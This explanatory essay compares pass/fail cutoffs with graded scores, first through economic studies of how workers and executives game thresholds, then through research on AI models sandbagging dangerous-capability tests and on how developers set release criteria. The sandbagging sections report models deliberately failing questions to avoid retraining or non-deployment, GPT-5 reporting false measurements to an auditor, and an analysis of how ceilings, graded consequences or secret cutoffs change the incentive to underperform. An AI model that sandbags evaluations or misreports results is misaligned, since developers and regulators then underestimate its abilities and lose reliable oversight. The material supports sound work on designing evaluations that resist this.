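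A pass rate is easier to interpret when it is published with the average score on the same outputs, the number of tasks and attempts, and margins of error for the pass rate and the average. The publisher should set the cutoff in advance. The medical guidelines *Reporting Recommendations for Tumor Marker Prognostic Studies (REMARK)* warn against picking the cutoff that gives the most impressive result. They accept categories for making decisions but call them unnecessary for statistical analysis.

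If scores follow a known distribution, a publisher can calculate the pass rate from the average and spread, which makes it as precise as the average. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes this method for medical data. The method suits benchmarks with many small steps better than ones where most attempts score either zero or full marks. For the latter, publishing each task's raw scores on every attempt is more useful, because readers can apply their own cutoff and see which tasks a model fails every time.

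## Checking a cutoff against how people respond to one

Employers, schools and health systems have long used cutoffs to pay and judge people, and economists have measured how people responded. Their findings apply most directly to the staff who build, test and approve AI models, since they know the scoring rule and can act on it. The findings are also useful for checking calculations like the earlier one about companies near a notch.

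### Who tries harder and who gives up

Grant, in *The Essential Economics of Threshold-Based Incentives*, models a person whose result is the sum of usual ability, extra effort and luck. Effort then depends on how far the person's usual result is from the cutoff. Suppose that passing is worth 10, that *e* points of extra effort cost *e*² ÷ 20, and that luck has a standard deviation of 3 points. Someone who usually falls *g* points short chooses *e* to maximize

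10 × N((*e* − *g*) ÷ 3) − *e*² ÷ 20

where N is the bell-curve function from the earlier calculations. The best choices are:

| Usual result | Extra effort, in points | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 below the cutoff | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10 below | 11.6 | 70% |
| 5 below | 8.0 | 84% |
| At the cutoff | 4.4 | 93% |
| 5 above | 1.4 | 98% |

The people who try hardest are only slightly better than those who don't try at all. People who would probably pass anyway still make some effort, in case they have bad luck.

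*Setting Pay for Performance Targets* (Dowd, Feldman and Nersesian, 2013) estimated how high a target could be before some medical practices would give up on reaching it. A health plan rewarded a network of practices for prescribing generic drugs instead of brand-name ones, and the network paid each practice only if its share of generics reached a target. The study estimated that the average share would have been 58.3% without the reward and 65.8% with the best target, which was 77%. With a target above 80%, practices that started below 58.3% would stop improving. These figures come from a fitted model, not from a trial that assigned targets at random. They suggest that a good target can be well above what the average participant will reach, so a low pass rate alone doesn't prove that a target is too high.

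Schools can also neglect pupils who are far from the line. Grant cites work by Neal and Schanzenbach as evidence that fits the theory. They found that when Chicago schools were judged on how many pupils reached a proficiency mark, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest.

A cap on rewards can weaken effort, just as a distant target can. Chicago Booth describes a study of a sales force that had quotas and a ceiling on rewarded sales. The researchers could predict a salesperson's results for the rest of the quarter from how far that person was from the quota or ceiling. The company then adopted a version of the researchers' plan, which relied less on quotas, and revenue rose 9%, or about $12 million a year.

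Sometimes people barely respond to a cutoff. Grant and Green (*The Simple Economics of Thresholds*, 2009) used instructors' gradebooks from two universities to test whether students close to a higher letter grade did unusually well on the final exam. They rejected all five predictions of the theory that they tested. Either the students didn't study more or the extra study didn't help. In another test by Grant, runners trying to finish a hundred-mile race in under 24 hours behaved as the theory predicts. One difference is that a runner can see the clock and speed up, while a student can't be sure that another evening's work will add the missing points. A cutoff is therefore more likely to change behaviour if people can tell how close they are and have a reliable way to improve their score.

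### Moving results across the line

People close to a cutoff can also change when a result counts or how much it costs to get. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their accounting year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle, beyond ordinary seasonal changes. An earlier version, Oyer (1995), *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, reports that prices in many industries also fall towards the end of the year, but not by enough to explain the whole pattern. The rest could be extra effort or sales moved from one year to another, which industry totals can't separate.

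Data on individual deals make the timing easier to see. Larkin studied a business software company whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more in a period (*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, 2014). The data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of about $350,000 (Kwak, *The Cost of Comp Plans*, 2014). For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later.

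Suppose the commission is 5% up to a quota and 10% beyond it. Moving a $350,000 deal into a quarter when the salesperson is already over the quota raises the commission by $17,500. If the customer wants a further 5% off to sign then, the company loses $17,500 in revenue, but the salesperson loses only $1,750 of the commission. Larkin found that salespeople accepted lower prices when the timing increased their commission, and that this cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

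A reader with 25 years in the industry objected to Kwak's article, saying that salespeople usually need approval for such large discounts and that executives chasing quarterly results are the main cause. That may explain part of the general rush at the end of a quarter, but it explains less well why discounts were larger when the individual salesperson stood to gain. The executives' targets are also cutoffs, so a company may have to change both their targets and the salespeople's to stop the discounting.

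*Compensation goals and firm performance* (2016) looks at those executive targets, using 5,810 pay awards at 974 large US companies. Disproportionately more companies finished just above the target than just below it. Companies that barely beat an earnings-per-share target had higher abnormal accruals (accounting adjustments that ordinary business doesn't explain) and smaller changes in research spending than companies that barely missed one. The companies weren't randomly assigned, so these differences suggest how they reached their targets but don't prove it.

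The bunching was stronger when pay depended on a single measure, probably because it is hard to land just above several targets at once. It disappeared when the target was to do better than other companies. Executives can't aim just above a target that depends on rivals' results. Participants are therefore less able to make small adjustments when they don't know in advance where the cutoff will be.

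The people who run an evaluation can have cutoffs of their own. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2015) studied sales managers at 244 firms whose own quotas depended on their teams' sales. When a manager was close to quota, keeping a weak salesperson or lowering that person's quota could help the manager meet their own. According to Benson, this motive accounts for 13% to 15% of quota changes and decisions to keep weak performers. Someone who can relax another person's cutoff should not gain when that person passes.

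### Bunching without a jump in pay

An excess of results just above a threshold does not prove that people cheated or moved results around. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, found such an excess at thresholds where total pay didn't jump, in a business where they consider it practically impossible to shift sales over time.

The study covered 103 small shops run by a Chinese menswear company in 2016. Each team's monthly target was its sales in the same month of 2015. Reaching the target earned every member a bonus worth about 3.5% of monthly pay and raised the commission rate to 1.5 times the basic rate. The rate rose again at 1.3 and 1.6 times the target, without a further bonus.

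Standard theory predicts that teams should avoid finishing exactly at a point where only the rate rises. If a sale just below it was worth the effort, the next one pays more and should be worth the effort too. Kuhn and Yu tested this on the last day of the month, when a team had its final chance to reach a line. They counted a line as reachable if it was less than three typical days' sales away, and measured how often the team's sales fell within the $100 band that contained it:

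| Line | Change in pay | Usual chance of landing in the band | Increase when reachable on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Bonus and higher rate | 10.3% | 9.2 points |
| 1.3 × target | Higher rate only | 7.7% | 11.4 points |
| 1.6 × target | Higher rate only | 5.9% | 14.9 points |

The evidence is weakest for the highest line, which few teams came near and where the monthly totals show no bunching. But the result at 1.3 times the target is strong enough to contradict the standard theory, and there was no significant bunching at twelve made-up lines.

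Kuhn and Yu think the teams used the cutoffs as shared goals. Pay slips labelled the ranges "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb", and team leaders often encouraged staff to reach the next one. Only teams of more than two bunched at the cutoffs, which fits the idea that a group needs a goal to coordinate its efforts. The effect was strongest when the cutoff was between one and two days' sales away.

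If an AI developer replaces a pass/fail bonus with a graded one, the cutoff may still affect behavior if managers keep the labels for scores. A team told that 80% is "excellent" may aim for 80% even if nothing else depends on it.

### A deadline and a running average

In 2011 the US Patent Office added a graded measure to an existing cutoff. Its examiners already had to complete a certain amount of work every two weeks. The office kept this quota but also began scoring examiners on the average number of days they took to process their cases, and this score made up 20% of their performance rating. Finishing a review on Tuesday instead of the following Monday now helped an examiner's rating, even when both dates fell within the same quota period.

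Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, compared first reviews by senior examiners, who could approve their own work, in the three years before and after the reform:

| | 2008–2010 | 2012–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews finished on the last day of the quota period | 41.5% | 21.4% |
| Approved at first review, if finished on the last day | 5.0% | 18.1% |
| Approved at first review, if finished earlier | 23.4% | 18.2% |
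| Average days to final decision, if first reviewed on the last day | 333 | 262 |
| Average days to final decision, if first reviewed earlier | 252 | 240 |

Frakes and Wasserman attribute the low approval rate on the last day to what they call shotgun rejections. An examiner short of time could issue a weak rejection, get credit for the review, and correct the decision in a later round. An approval was final, so a hurried one was riskier. Most of the rejected inventions eventually got patents, but the extra round delayed those patents by months. Frakes and Wasserman accept that examiners may also have saved difficult cases for the end of the period, which could explain part of the pattern.

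Faster work could have meant worse decisions. To check, the study looked at decisions on the same inventions by the European Patent Office, which spends more on each application. It also compared senior examiners with junior ones, who needed a supervisor's approval and so had less control over timing. Applications moved faster after the reform, and accuracy didn't fall.

The reform is not a clean comparison of a graded score with a cutoff. The two-week quota stayed, and the new bonuses, worth 0.25% to 0.75% of salary per quarter, also depended on reaching set targets. The office also began paying for speed, which would probably have sped up the work under many designs. But the evidence shows that a deadline doesn't have to cause a rush if people also have a reason to finish earlier.

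### Holding back and taking chances

A target that rises after a good year gives people a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman published a well-known model of it in 1980, and a simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a worker earns a bonus for each point above the target, and each year the target moves a fraction λ of the way from its old level to the worker's latest result. One extra point this year raises the next targets by λ, then λ(1 − λ), then λ(1 − λ)², and so on. If the worker discounts future pay at a rate *r* per year, the lost bonuses add up to λ ÷ (*r* + λ) of the original gain. What remains is

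share of the gain kept = *r* ÷ (*r* + λ)

When *r* is 10% and the target moves halfway to the latest result, the worker keeps a sixth of the apparent reward for an extra point. If the target moves a tenth of the way, the worker keeps half.

*Compensation goals and firm performance* finds two patterns consistent with executives deliberately holding back. Targets rose with past performance, and companies that finished just above their target were more likely to meet the next one. However, a company with stable results could also produce both patterns. Executives had another reason to care about the target, because chief executives who missed it were more likely to lose their jobs, even after controlling for actual performance.

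In Kuhn and Yu's data, the menswear company avoided the problem because it waited until 2015 was over to announce that 2015 sales would determine the 2016 targets. That works only once, because staff will then expect each year's result to affect the next year's target. An employer who wants full effort every year can instead base the target on something the worker doesn't control, such as results elsewhere.

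Commission rates that rise with sales can also encourage risk-taking, even if pay never jumps at a cutoff. Suppose a salesperson earns 1 per sale up to 100 sales and 1.5 for each sale beyond that. A steady method that always produces 100 sales earns 100. A risky method that is equally likely to produce 80 or 120 sales has the same average sales but earns 80 or 130, an average of 105. Kuhn and Yu cite three studies, including one by Chevalier and Ellison, that found changes in risk-taking when rewards accelerate. A developer who gives extra credit for the last few points of a score should therefore check whether results have become more variable.

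### The case for paying in a straight line

In 1987 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave conditions under which the best pay scheme is a fixed amount plus a constant rate per unit of output. In their model, the worker adjusts effort continuously while watching results build up, and random shocks are equally likely to help or hurt throughout the period. The worker dislikes risk to the same degree whether richer or poorer. Under these assumptions the employer faces the same problem at every moment, so the best incentive stays the same throughout, and only a constant rate per unit of output provides that.

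When a bonus depends on reaching a target, the incentive to keep selling depends on luck earlier in the period. Suppose a salesperson sells 10 units in an average month, with a standard deviation of 3, and gets a bonus of 100 for reaching an annual target. With a month left and 8 units to go, one more unit adds about 10.6 to the expected bonus. With 20 units to go it adds about 0.05, and once the target is met it adds nothing. Straight-line pay, which gives the same amount for every unit, loses its special advantage if the worker can't see results along the way, or if effort is much more valuable at some times than at others.

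Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) persuaded a pharmaceutical company in an emerging market to make roughly this change, replacing quarterly bonuses with commissions in 458 sales territories. Staff earned a fixed rate on sales above a lower quota, set so that a group reaching its old quota would earn the same as before. Sales productivity rose by about 24%, with the largest gains among the weakest groups. Salespeople also moved fewer orders between periods. Under both plans, those close to the quota tended to bring orders forward and those unlikely to reach it tended to delay them, but both habits were worse under bonuses.

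Some of the gain among weaker groups may come from the lower quota, since groups that had no hope of a bonus could now earn something. The study also compares one company before and after a change, so the 24% is less certain than a result from a randomized trial would be.

Holmström and Milgrom warned in 1991 that when pay depends on only some of a job's tasks, a stronger incentive can draw effort away from the rest. Both cutoffs and graded scores can cause this. The pharmaceutical company had this problem because visits to pharmacies produced orders that counted towards pay, while visits to doctors built demand that nobody could credit to a particular salesperson. Staff neglected such unpaid tasks more under commissions than under bonuses, especially once they had met the quota. After that point, another order earned nothing under the bonus plan, so they lost no pay by visiting a doctor.

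How much an incentive for one task crowds out other work depends on how the tasks affect each other. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025), in *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, call tasks substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. They studied family practices in England, whose pay depends on many separate tasks, such as testing diabetic patients and reviewing patients with asthma. The rate for each task changes at set levels of performance. Practices that have settled at one of these levels should barely adjust that task when pay for another changes, so they serve as a comparison group for practices elsewhere on the scale. In 2011, seven years after the scheme began, several tasks were complements and none were substitutes. By then the practices had had time to hire nurses, so a new incentive may still crowd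 out other work.

### The case for a bonus at a target

Under other assumptions, a cutoff is the best rule. Suppose a worker cares only about average pay, and the employer can pay anything from 0 to 100. A little more effort makes results above the expected one more likely and results below it less likely. So the employer creates the strongest incentive by setting a target at the expected result and paying 100 for anything above it and 0 for anything below.

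If scores average 50 on a scale of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, this bonus rewards each extra point about four times as strongly as pay proportional to the score that costs the same on average. But the employer has to know what scores to expect, because the incentive from any cutoff weakens when the true average is far from it.

Grant and Green give another argument, based on measurement error. An employer who knows that test scores are noisy will treat a high score as partly luck and pay less for each extra point. If the error varies as much as true performance, the employer will credit only half of each gain, as with a noisy reward model, so people may make too little effort. A cutoff can correct this by concentrating the reward at the passing score. In Grant and Green's simulations, however, a cutoff usually helped only when people would otherwise have made very little effort.

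Bonuses increased output in several field studies. Steenburgh (2008) concludes that lump-sum bonuses mainly led salespeople to work harder, with less effect on the timing of orders. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* (Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir, 2013) also found that quota bonuses improved performance. In the menswear shops, daily sales were 41% higher when the bonus target was within reach on the last day of the month, and 33% higher at the next threshold, where only the commission rate rose. These gains apply only to days when a team was close to a threshold, so they don't show how much the plan added over a whole year.

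The way an employer pays a bonus can affect results even if the target stays the same. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses either after meeting a target or in advance, with repayment if they missed it. The estimates are imprecise but point to substantially worse results under prepayment, partly because it strengthened the incentive for gaming. Some behavioural economists had expected the threat of a loss to increase effort.

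Kishore and colleagues' results are consistent with the studies in favour of bonuses, because a bonus can increase output compared with no incentive and still do worse than a commission. Bonuses work best when most people are within reach of the target, the measure covers most of what matters, and nobody can easily shift results between periods.

### What carries over to models

Salespeople read their pay plan and decide what to do about it. A model in training may never see the scoring rule, and the updates change its behaviour anyway. The predictions about people therefore have to be checked separately for the staff and for the model:

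| Response | What to check before adopting the cutoff | Staff | Model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up | How many results are far below the line | They stop trying | It gets too few rewarded samples to learn from |
| Moving results across the line | Who controls timing, retries and marking | Likely if the stakes are high | Needs knowledge of the rule, or a shortcut that training reinforces |
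| Holding back | Whether a good result raises the next target | Likely if they expect it to | Needs an ability to anticipate later consequences |
| Gambling | How widely results vary around the line | Likely if failures cost them little | Can happen without any knowledge of the rule |
| Neglecting other work | Scores on abilities that the rule leaves out | Likely if tasks compete for time | Likely if one behaviour interferes with another |

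Effort is the biggest difference. A model doesn't get tired or prefer to go home early, so it has no direct equivalent of the cost in Grant's theory. The nearest thing is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, sliding the whole curve up by *e* points costs

β × *e*² ÷ 2*s*²

where β is the strength of the penalty. With *s* = 3 and β = 0.9, this equals *e*² ÷ 20, the cost that led people 11 points below the cutoff to give up.

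Training has an option those people lacked. It can make the rare successful answers more common without shifting the whole curve. At 11 points below the cutoff, about one answer in 8,100 passes by luck. With a reward of 10 for passing, the best policy under the same penalty would pass about 89% of the time. In practice, training has to sample a success before it can reinforce it, and only about one in 500 groups of 16 samples would contain one. The model might therefore need only more samples, while a worker who has given up needs a closer target or a better chance of reaching it.

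The arguments for particular pay schemes also apply differently to models. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so rewards don't need to be steady, as pay might for a cautious worker. Rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, which fits the argument for paying a bonus at a target. But a model practises on thousands of questions of varying difficulty, and a single cutoff can't be set at its expected result on all of them. A graded score keeps some incentive to improve on every question, provided it measures real progress.

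Holmström and Milgrom's warning about unmeasured tasks applies even without human motives. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were supported, it got worse at general chat. This happened because the updates that raised its score also changed behaviour the reward didn't measure, not because the model chose to neglect chat to save effort. Developers therefore need to track abilities the reward doesn't measure, whether they use a cutoff or a graded reward.

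## Testing a model that has a reason to score below the line

Employees who expect a good year to raise next year's target have a reason to hold back. A model could have a similar reason to sandbag on a test of dangerous abilities, meaning fail it on purpose, because a high score may lead its developers to retrain it, remove a skill or withhold the model from users. If the model sandbags, its developers will underestimate what it can do.

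To sandbag, a model must know or guess what a high score leads to, be disposed to avoid that result, and be able to lower its score on purpose.

### Believing the rule

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave data-analysis questions to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. They gave it the goal of helping as many users as possible. They also told it that if it scored high on a dangerous-capability test, its developers would modify it so that it could no longer help anyone, and that it should covertly score low enough to avoid this.

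In one condition, each question came with a note presenting it as part of such a test, with 20 questions and a ceiling of 10 correct answers. According to the note, the model already had 10 right and needed to score low on this question. Kimi never gave a deliberately wrong answer without the note, but with the note it did so on 43% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly.

Most of the remaining honest answers came from Kimi doubting the note. It expressed doubt in its written reasoning on half of the questions and sandbagged on only about 6% of those, compared with about 95% of the questions where it accepted the note. The researchers then trained it on invented documents that described the test and its ceiling as real. Doubt almost disappeared, and sandbagging rose to 96%. The documents also made the consequences sound worse, with models above the ceiling losing the ability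 to run code and going out of service within a month, so part of the increase may come from higher stakes.

### Controlling the score

Models differ widely in how well they can hit a chosen score. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested this by telling models to reach target accuracies between 0% and 100% on 200 exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed its targets by 11 points on average, GPT-4o by 23 and QwQ-32B by 40. QwQ-32B showed almost no control. It scored 90% when it had no target, and a model that scored 90% regardless of the target would also miss by about 40 points.

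Shanghai AI Lab's test measures how well a model obeys an instruction to fail. The lab treats a larger miss as a sign of safety, so a model can look safe because it follows instructions badly.

Imprecise control also changes what sandbagging looks like. If Gemini's scores followed a bell curve centred on the target, their standard deviation would be about 14 points. To be 95% sure of finishing below a line at 50%, the model would have to aim for about 27%. Its scores would then not cluster beside the cutoff, which is the pattern economists look for in people.

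How reliably a model can fail on purpose also depends on the task. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, put models under strong pressure to fail and found that some planned to give a wrong answer and then gave the right one. GPT-4o-mini did this on 78% of the exam questions it could otherwise answer. On simple arithmetic, where a model that knows the answer can fail by choosing any other option, the share was only about 4% to 8% for the two models examined.

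### Where the motive comes from

In the experiments with Kimi and in the Shanghai tests, researchers told the models to underperform. A current model given such instructions can also escape detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports undetected sandbagging in adversarial tests, and investigators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones.

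Other tests give the model a goal that a high score would frustrate, without telling it to fail. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published the best-known example in December 2024, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The model had the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research, and it learned that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. It scored lower with that information than without it, and its reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

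Apollo Research saw the same behaviour in 2025 when it tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before the model's release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes sandbagged to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The report doesn't give a rate for sandbagging alone, but across 24 test environments, GPT-5 took some kind of covert action in 2.46% of samples, compared with 5.12% for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

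In one of these tests, GPT-5 reported a false measurement to an auditor in 3% of runs when given an ordinary goal, and in 21% when the instructions stressed that nothing but the goal mattered. If sandbagging depends as much on wording, a rate from one such test can't predict how often a model would sandbag elsewhere.

There is little evidence that models sandbag without either kind of prompting. Haroen and colleagues first tested 13 open models in scenarios with threats such as decommissioning, looking for any that would behave well only because they suspected oversight. None did so reliably. The test looked for hidden misbehaviour in general, so it is only indirect evidence about sandbagging. Anthropic, in an account that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging.

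OpenAI cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. Its tests also look for "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. Sandbagging fits that definition, but if a model sandbags without writing down its reasons, the low score may be the only evidence.

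### Whether the tests suggest the answer

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Trainers unknowingly prompted a chimpanzee called Nim to make the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield's team worries that tests of AI models similarly prompt the behavior testers are looking for.

Their clearest example is an early and widely cited paper on sandbagging. It compared models trained or instructed to do badly on hazardous questions with models given no such instruction. The results are consistent with models' ordinary tendency to do what people tell them.

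The criticism also applies to tests that supply a goal. A model given two conflicting pieces of text may follow either one, and a menacing story makes this look sinister. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. It might recommend either, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. Apollo's arithmetic test compared scores with and without the warning, so it controlled for the warning itself, but the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason to fail.

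*Lessons from a Chimp* also answers some likely objections. One is that a single example is enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that it may be a fluke, so researchers still need to measure how often the behaviour recurs. Another objection is that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to. They agree that the ability creates a risk, but consider it a different order of risk if the model is fully compliant, because people can then tell it what to do. They also accept that rapid progress sometimes justifies publishing before every control is in place.

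Chaudhary ran a comparison closer to what the critics ask for. The models found a file beside the test questions that described the consequences of their score. In one condition, a low score would lead developers to remove abilities. In the other, a score above 50% would. The table gives accuracy in the first condition, then in the second:

| Model | Arithmetic | School mathematics | Programming | Exam questions |
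|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8 → 99.7 | 94.7 → 94.5 | 87.2 → 86.6 | 80.3 → 80.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8 → 97.8 | 93.2 → 93.8 | 82.9 → 87.8 | 81.8 → 78.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 → 93.8 | 96.0 → 93.7 | 86.6 → 86.0 | 73.5 → 72.2 |

Only Llama's drop on arithmetic is clearly larger than chance, and even there the average stayed far above 50%. Reading the rule was not enough to make these models sandbag much, but they are old and fairly weak, and a newer model might make the connection more readily. The averages also don't show how Llama lost its 4.4 points. It could have made a few extra errors in every run, which would not have avoided the penalty, or failed completely in a small number of runs. Scores for each run would show which happened.

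Another control would keep the cutoff but make its consequence harmless. For example, researchers could tell the model that scoring above 50% changes the colour of a chart. If its score fell as much as it does under a threat, the drop would come from mentioning a cutoff at all. Moon found a similar effect with abstention, where a line mentioning the option to abstain had far more effect than the threshold itself.

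A developer who needs an accurate score doesn't need to resolve all of this dispute first. If a model underperforms because of a hint in a file, its score will be misleading whatever explains its behaviour. The dispute matters more for predicting how a model will act when nobody has given it a motive.

### A ceiling or graded consequences

The earlier notch calculation can be reversed for a test on which high scores have bad consequences for the model. Suppose the test has 20 questions, and getting more than 10 right brings a loss of 80 for the model. Making *w* deliberate errors brings a loss of *w*², which represents whatever discourages those errors, such as training to answer honestly or the risk that someone notices. Under the graded alternative, each correct answer brings a loss of 4, which also adds up to 80 over the whole test.

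| Correct answers the model could give | Score with a ceiling of 10 | Score with graded consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 18 |

With the ceiling, models that could answer 12 and 16 questions both score 10, so their scores don't show the large difference in ability. The model that could answer all 20 scores 20, because 10 deliberate errors would carry a penalty of 100. With graded consequences, every model makes 2 deliberate errors. The scores still rank the models correctly, and a tester who knew the strength of the motive could add the 2 points back. But a tester can't look up a model's motives as an economist can look up a pay plan, and two versions of a model may have different motives.

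The prediction of a little shading everywhere depends on each additional error carrying a larger penalty than the last. That is plausible if a few errors look like ordinary mistakes and many look suspicious. If every deliberate error carries the same penalty, graded consequences produce an extreme result. With a penalty of 3 per error, the model does best by failing every question, since each correct answer carries a penalty of 4. With a penalty of 5 per error, it does best by failing none. Under the ceiling, the strongest model would make 10 errors in either case. Graded consequences could therefore produce much less sandbagging than a ceiling, or much more, depending on the penalty for deliberate errors, which nobody has measured.

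No published experiment seems to test the same model under both a ceiling and graded consequences. Chaudhary reversed which scores led to a penalty. Haroen and colleagues tried six other versions of their prompt, changing the organisation running the model, the form of the note or both, and found that training on the documents raised sandbagging from 47% to 86%. Neither experiment tested whether a ceiling affects behaviour differently from graded consequences.

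A small change to the Kimi test would be a useful start. The note put the model on question 15 with 10 correct answers, so one more would cross the ceiling. If the note gave it only 4 correct answers, getting all six remaining questions right would bring it to 10, and it would have no reason to get any wrong. A model that still gave wrong answers would be reacting to the warning without applying the rule. The researchers would also have to delete the line telling the model to score low on this question. For the graded version, they could replace the ceiling with a small amount of retraining for each correct answer.

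### Weakening the motive

As long as a higher score brings a worse outcome, neither rule removes the motive to sandbag. Developers can weaken that motive by making the outcome depend less on any one test. If the test in the example had only a 50% chance of deciding what happens, the expected loss would fall from 80 to 40. Under graded consequences, the model would then make 1 deliberate error instead of 2. With a ceiling, the maximum number of deliberate errors worth making would fall only from 8 to 6.

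Complete separation is harder, because developers run these tests to act on the results. They can achieve partial separation by deciding on some safeguards before testing, so that a low score can't remove them. They can also ask the same questions in an ordinary setting, with no sign that a high score is unwelcome, and use the higher of the two results. In the Kimi experiment, the model made no deliberate errors when the note was absent.

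Telling the model that a test has no consequences is a weaker remedy. If the assurance is false, the model has less reason to believe later ones, and Kimi often doubted what it read about a test even when the researchers wanted it to believe the text. A model may also form its own view of the grading rule, since GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of Apollo Research's samples.

Keeping the line secret stops the model from placing its score just below it, but still leaves the model a reason to make 2 errors. If the model in the example knows that there is a ceiling but thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, each correct answer raises the chance of crossing it by 1 in 20. The expected loss per correct answer is then 80 ÷ 20 = 4, the same as with graded consequences. The line may not stay secret, either. Training on documents convinced Kimi that its ceiling was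 real, and later models could learn about a company's published safety policy in the same way.

### Further training as a check on ability

Developers can also train the model on the test task and measure it again, to try to make the reason for a low score irrelevant. Taylor and colleagues tried this on models whose true ability they could check. One team had trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Other versions were honest but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test.

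Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks didn't work, nor did training the models not to refuse. Some honest models also improved, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But one example can teach a model very little, so most of the improvement probably reflects ability it already had, and the score after training is the better estimate of that ability.

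Demonstrations have an advantage over reinforcement learning when a model fails every sampled attempt on purpose, because the attempts form a zero-signal group and a pass/fail reward can't bring the ability back. Less consistent sandbagging is easier to undo. Kimi failed 96% of questions after its training. If a model failed each attempt at that rate, about half of all groups of 16 would contain a correct answer for training to reinforce.

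Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag because of a goal, which might resist the training. The researchers also used tests with clear right answers and built both types of sandbagging model from the same original. The demonstrations came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones under test. A company testing its best model may have no stronger model to use, so people would have to write the demonstrations, which gets harder as the tests approach the limits of what experts can do.

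## Writing release criteria and legal triggers

Even after measuring a dangerous ability as well as it can, a developer has to decide what to do about the result. Large AI companies make much of this decision in advance by writing release criteria, each of which names an ability and the safeguards a model with that ability needs. Governments set their own thresholds for legal duties, usually based on something easier to count, such as the amount of computation a developer used in training.

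### From a test result to a decision

A release criterion starts with a capability line, a written description of an ability. One line in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Testers can't have volunteers build a weapon, so they use exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks instead. Someone then has to judge which score on these tests corresponds to the line.

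The criterion also lists the safeguards Anthropic promises at this threshold: classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests and answers), exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and a set of security controls.

Many companies add a warning level, a lower score at which they test more thoroughly or start preparing safeguards. This margin allows for errors in the tests and for progress between tests. Anthropic's original policy had a similar buffer, set at a sixfold increase in scale.

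At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk assessment and any deployment plans that follow from it. If their case depends heavily on other companies' models already creating similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must also approve it. Otherwise, the decision rests with executives whose company loses revenue when a release is delayed.

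### How much margin to leave

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true ability of 70 on a 100-point test, and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The company acts if the result reaches the warning level. The table shows how often it would miss a dangerous model with a true ability of 72, and how often a safe model at 60 would cause a false alarm:

| Warning level | Missed danger, model at 72 | False alarm, model at 60 |
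|---|---|---|
| 70 | 34% | 2% |
| 65 | 8% | 16% |
| 60 | 1% | 50% |

With no margin, the company misses a third of the models that are slightly over the line. The right margin depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common dangerous models are. If 10 models in 100 are at 72 and the other 90 are at 60, a warning level of 65 catches about 9 of the dangerous models and causes 14 false alarms. A level of 60 catches nearly all 10 but causes 45 false alarms. The lower level is better only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm.

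Even at a warning level of 65, most alarms are false. Staff who have seen several false alarms may push for a higher level even though the current one is set correctly.

Random error isn't the only problem. A test may fail to bring out all of a model's ability, and the model may improve before the next test. To keep the chance of a miss at 5%, the company needs

margin = expected growth + ability the test leaves hidden + 1.64 × random error

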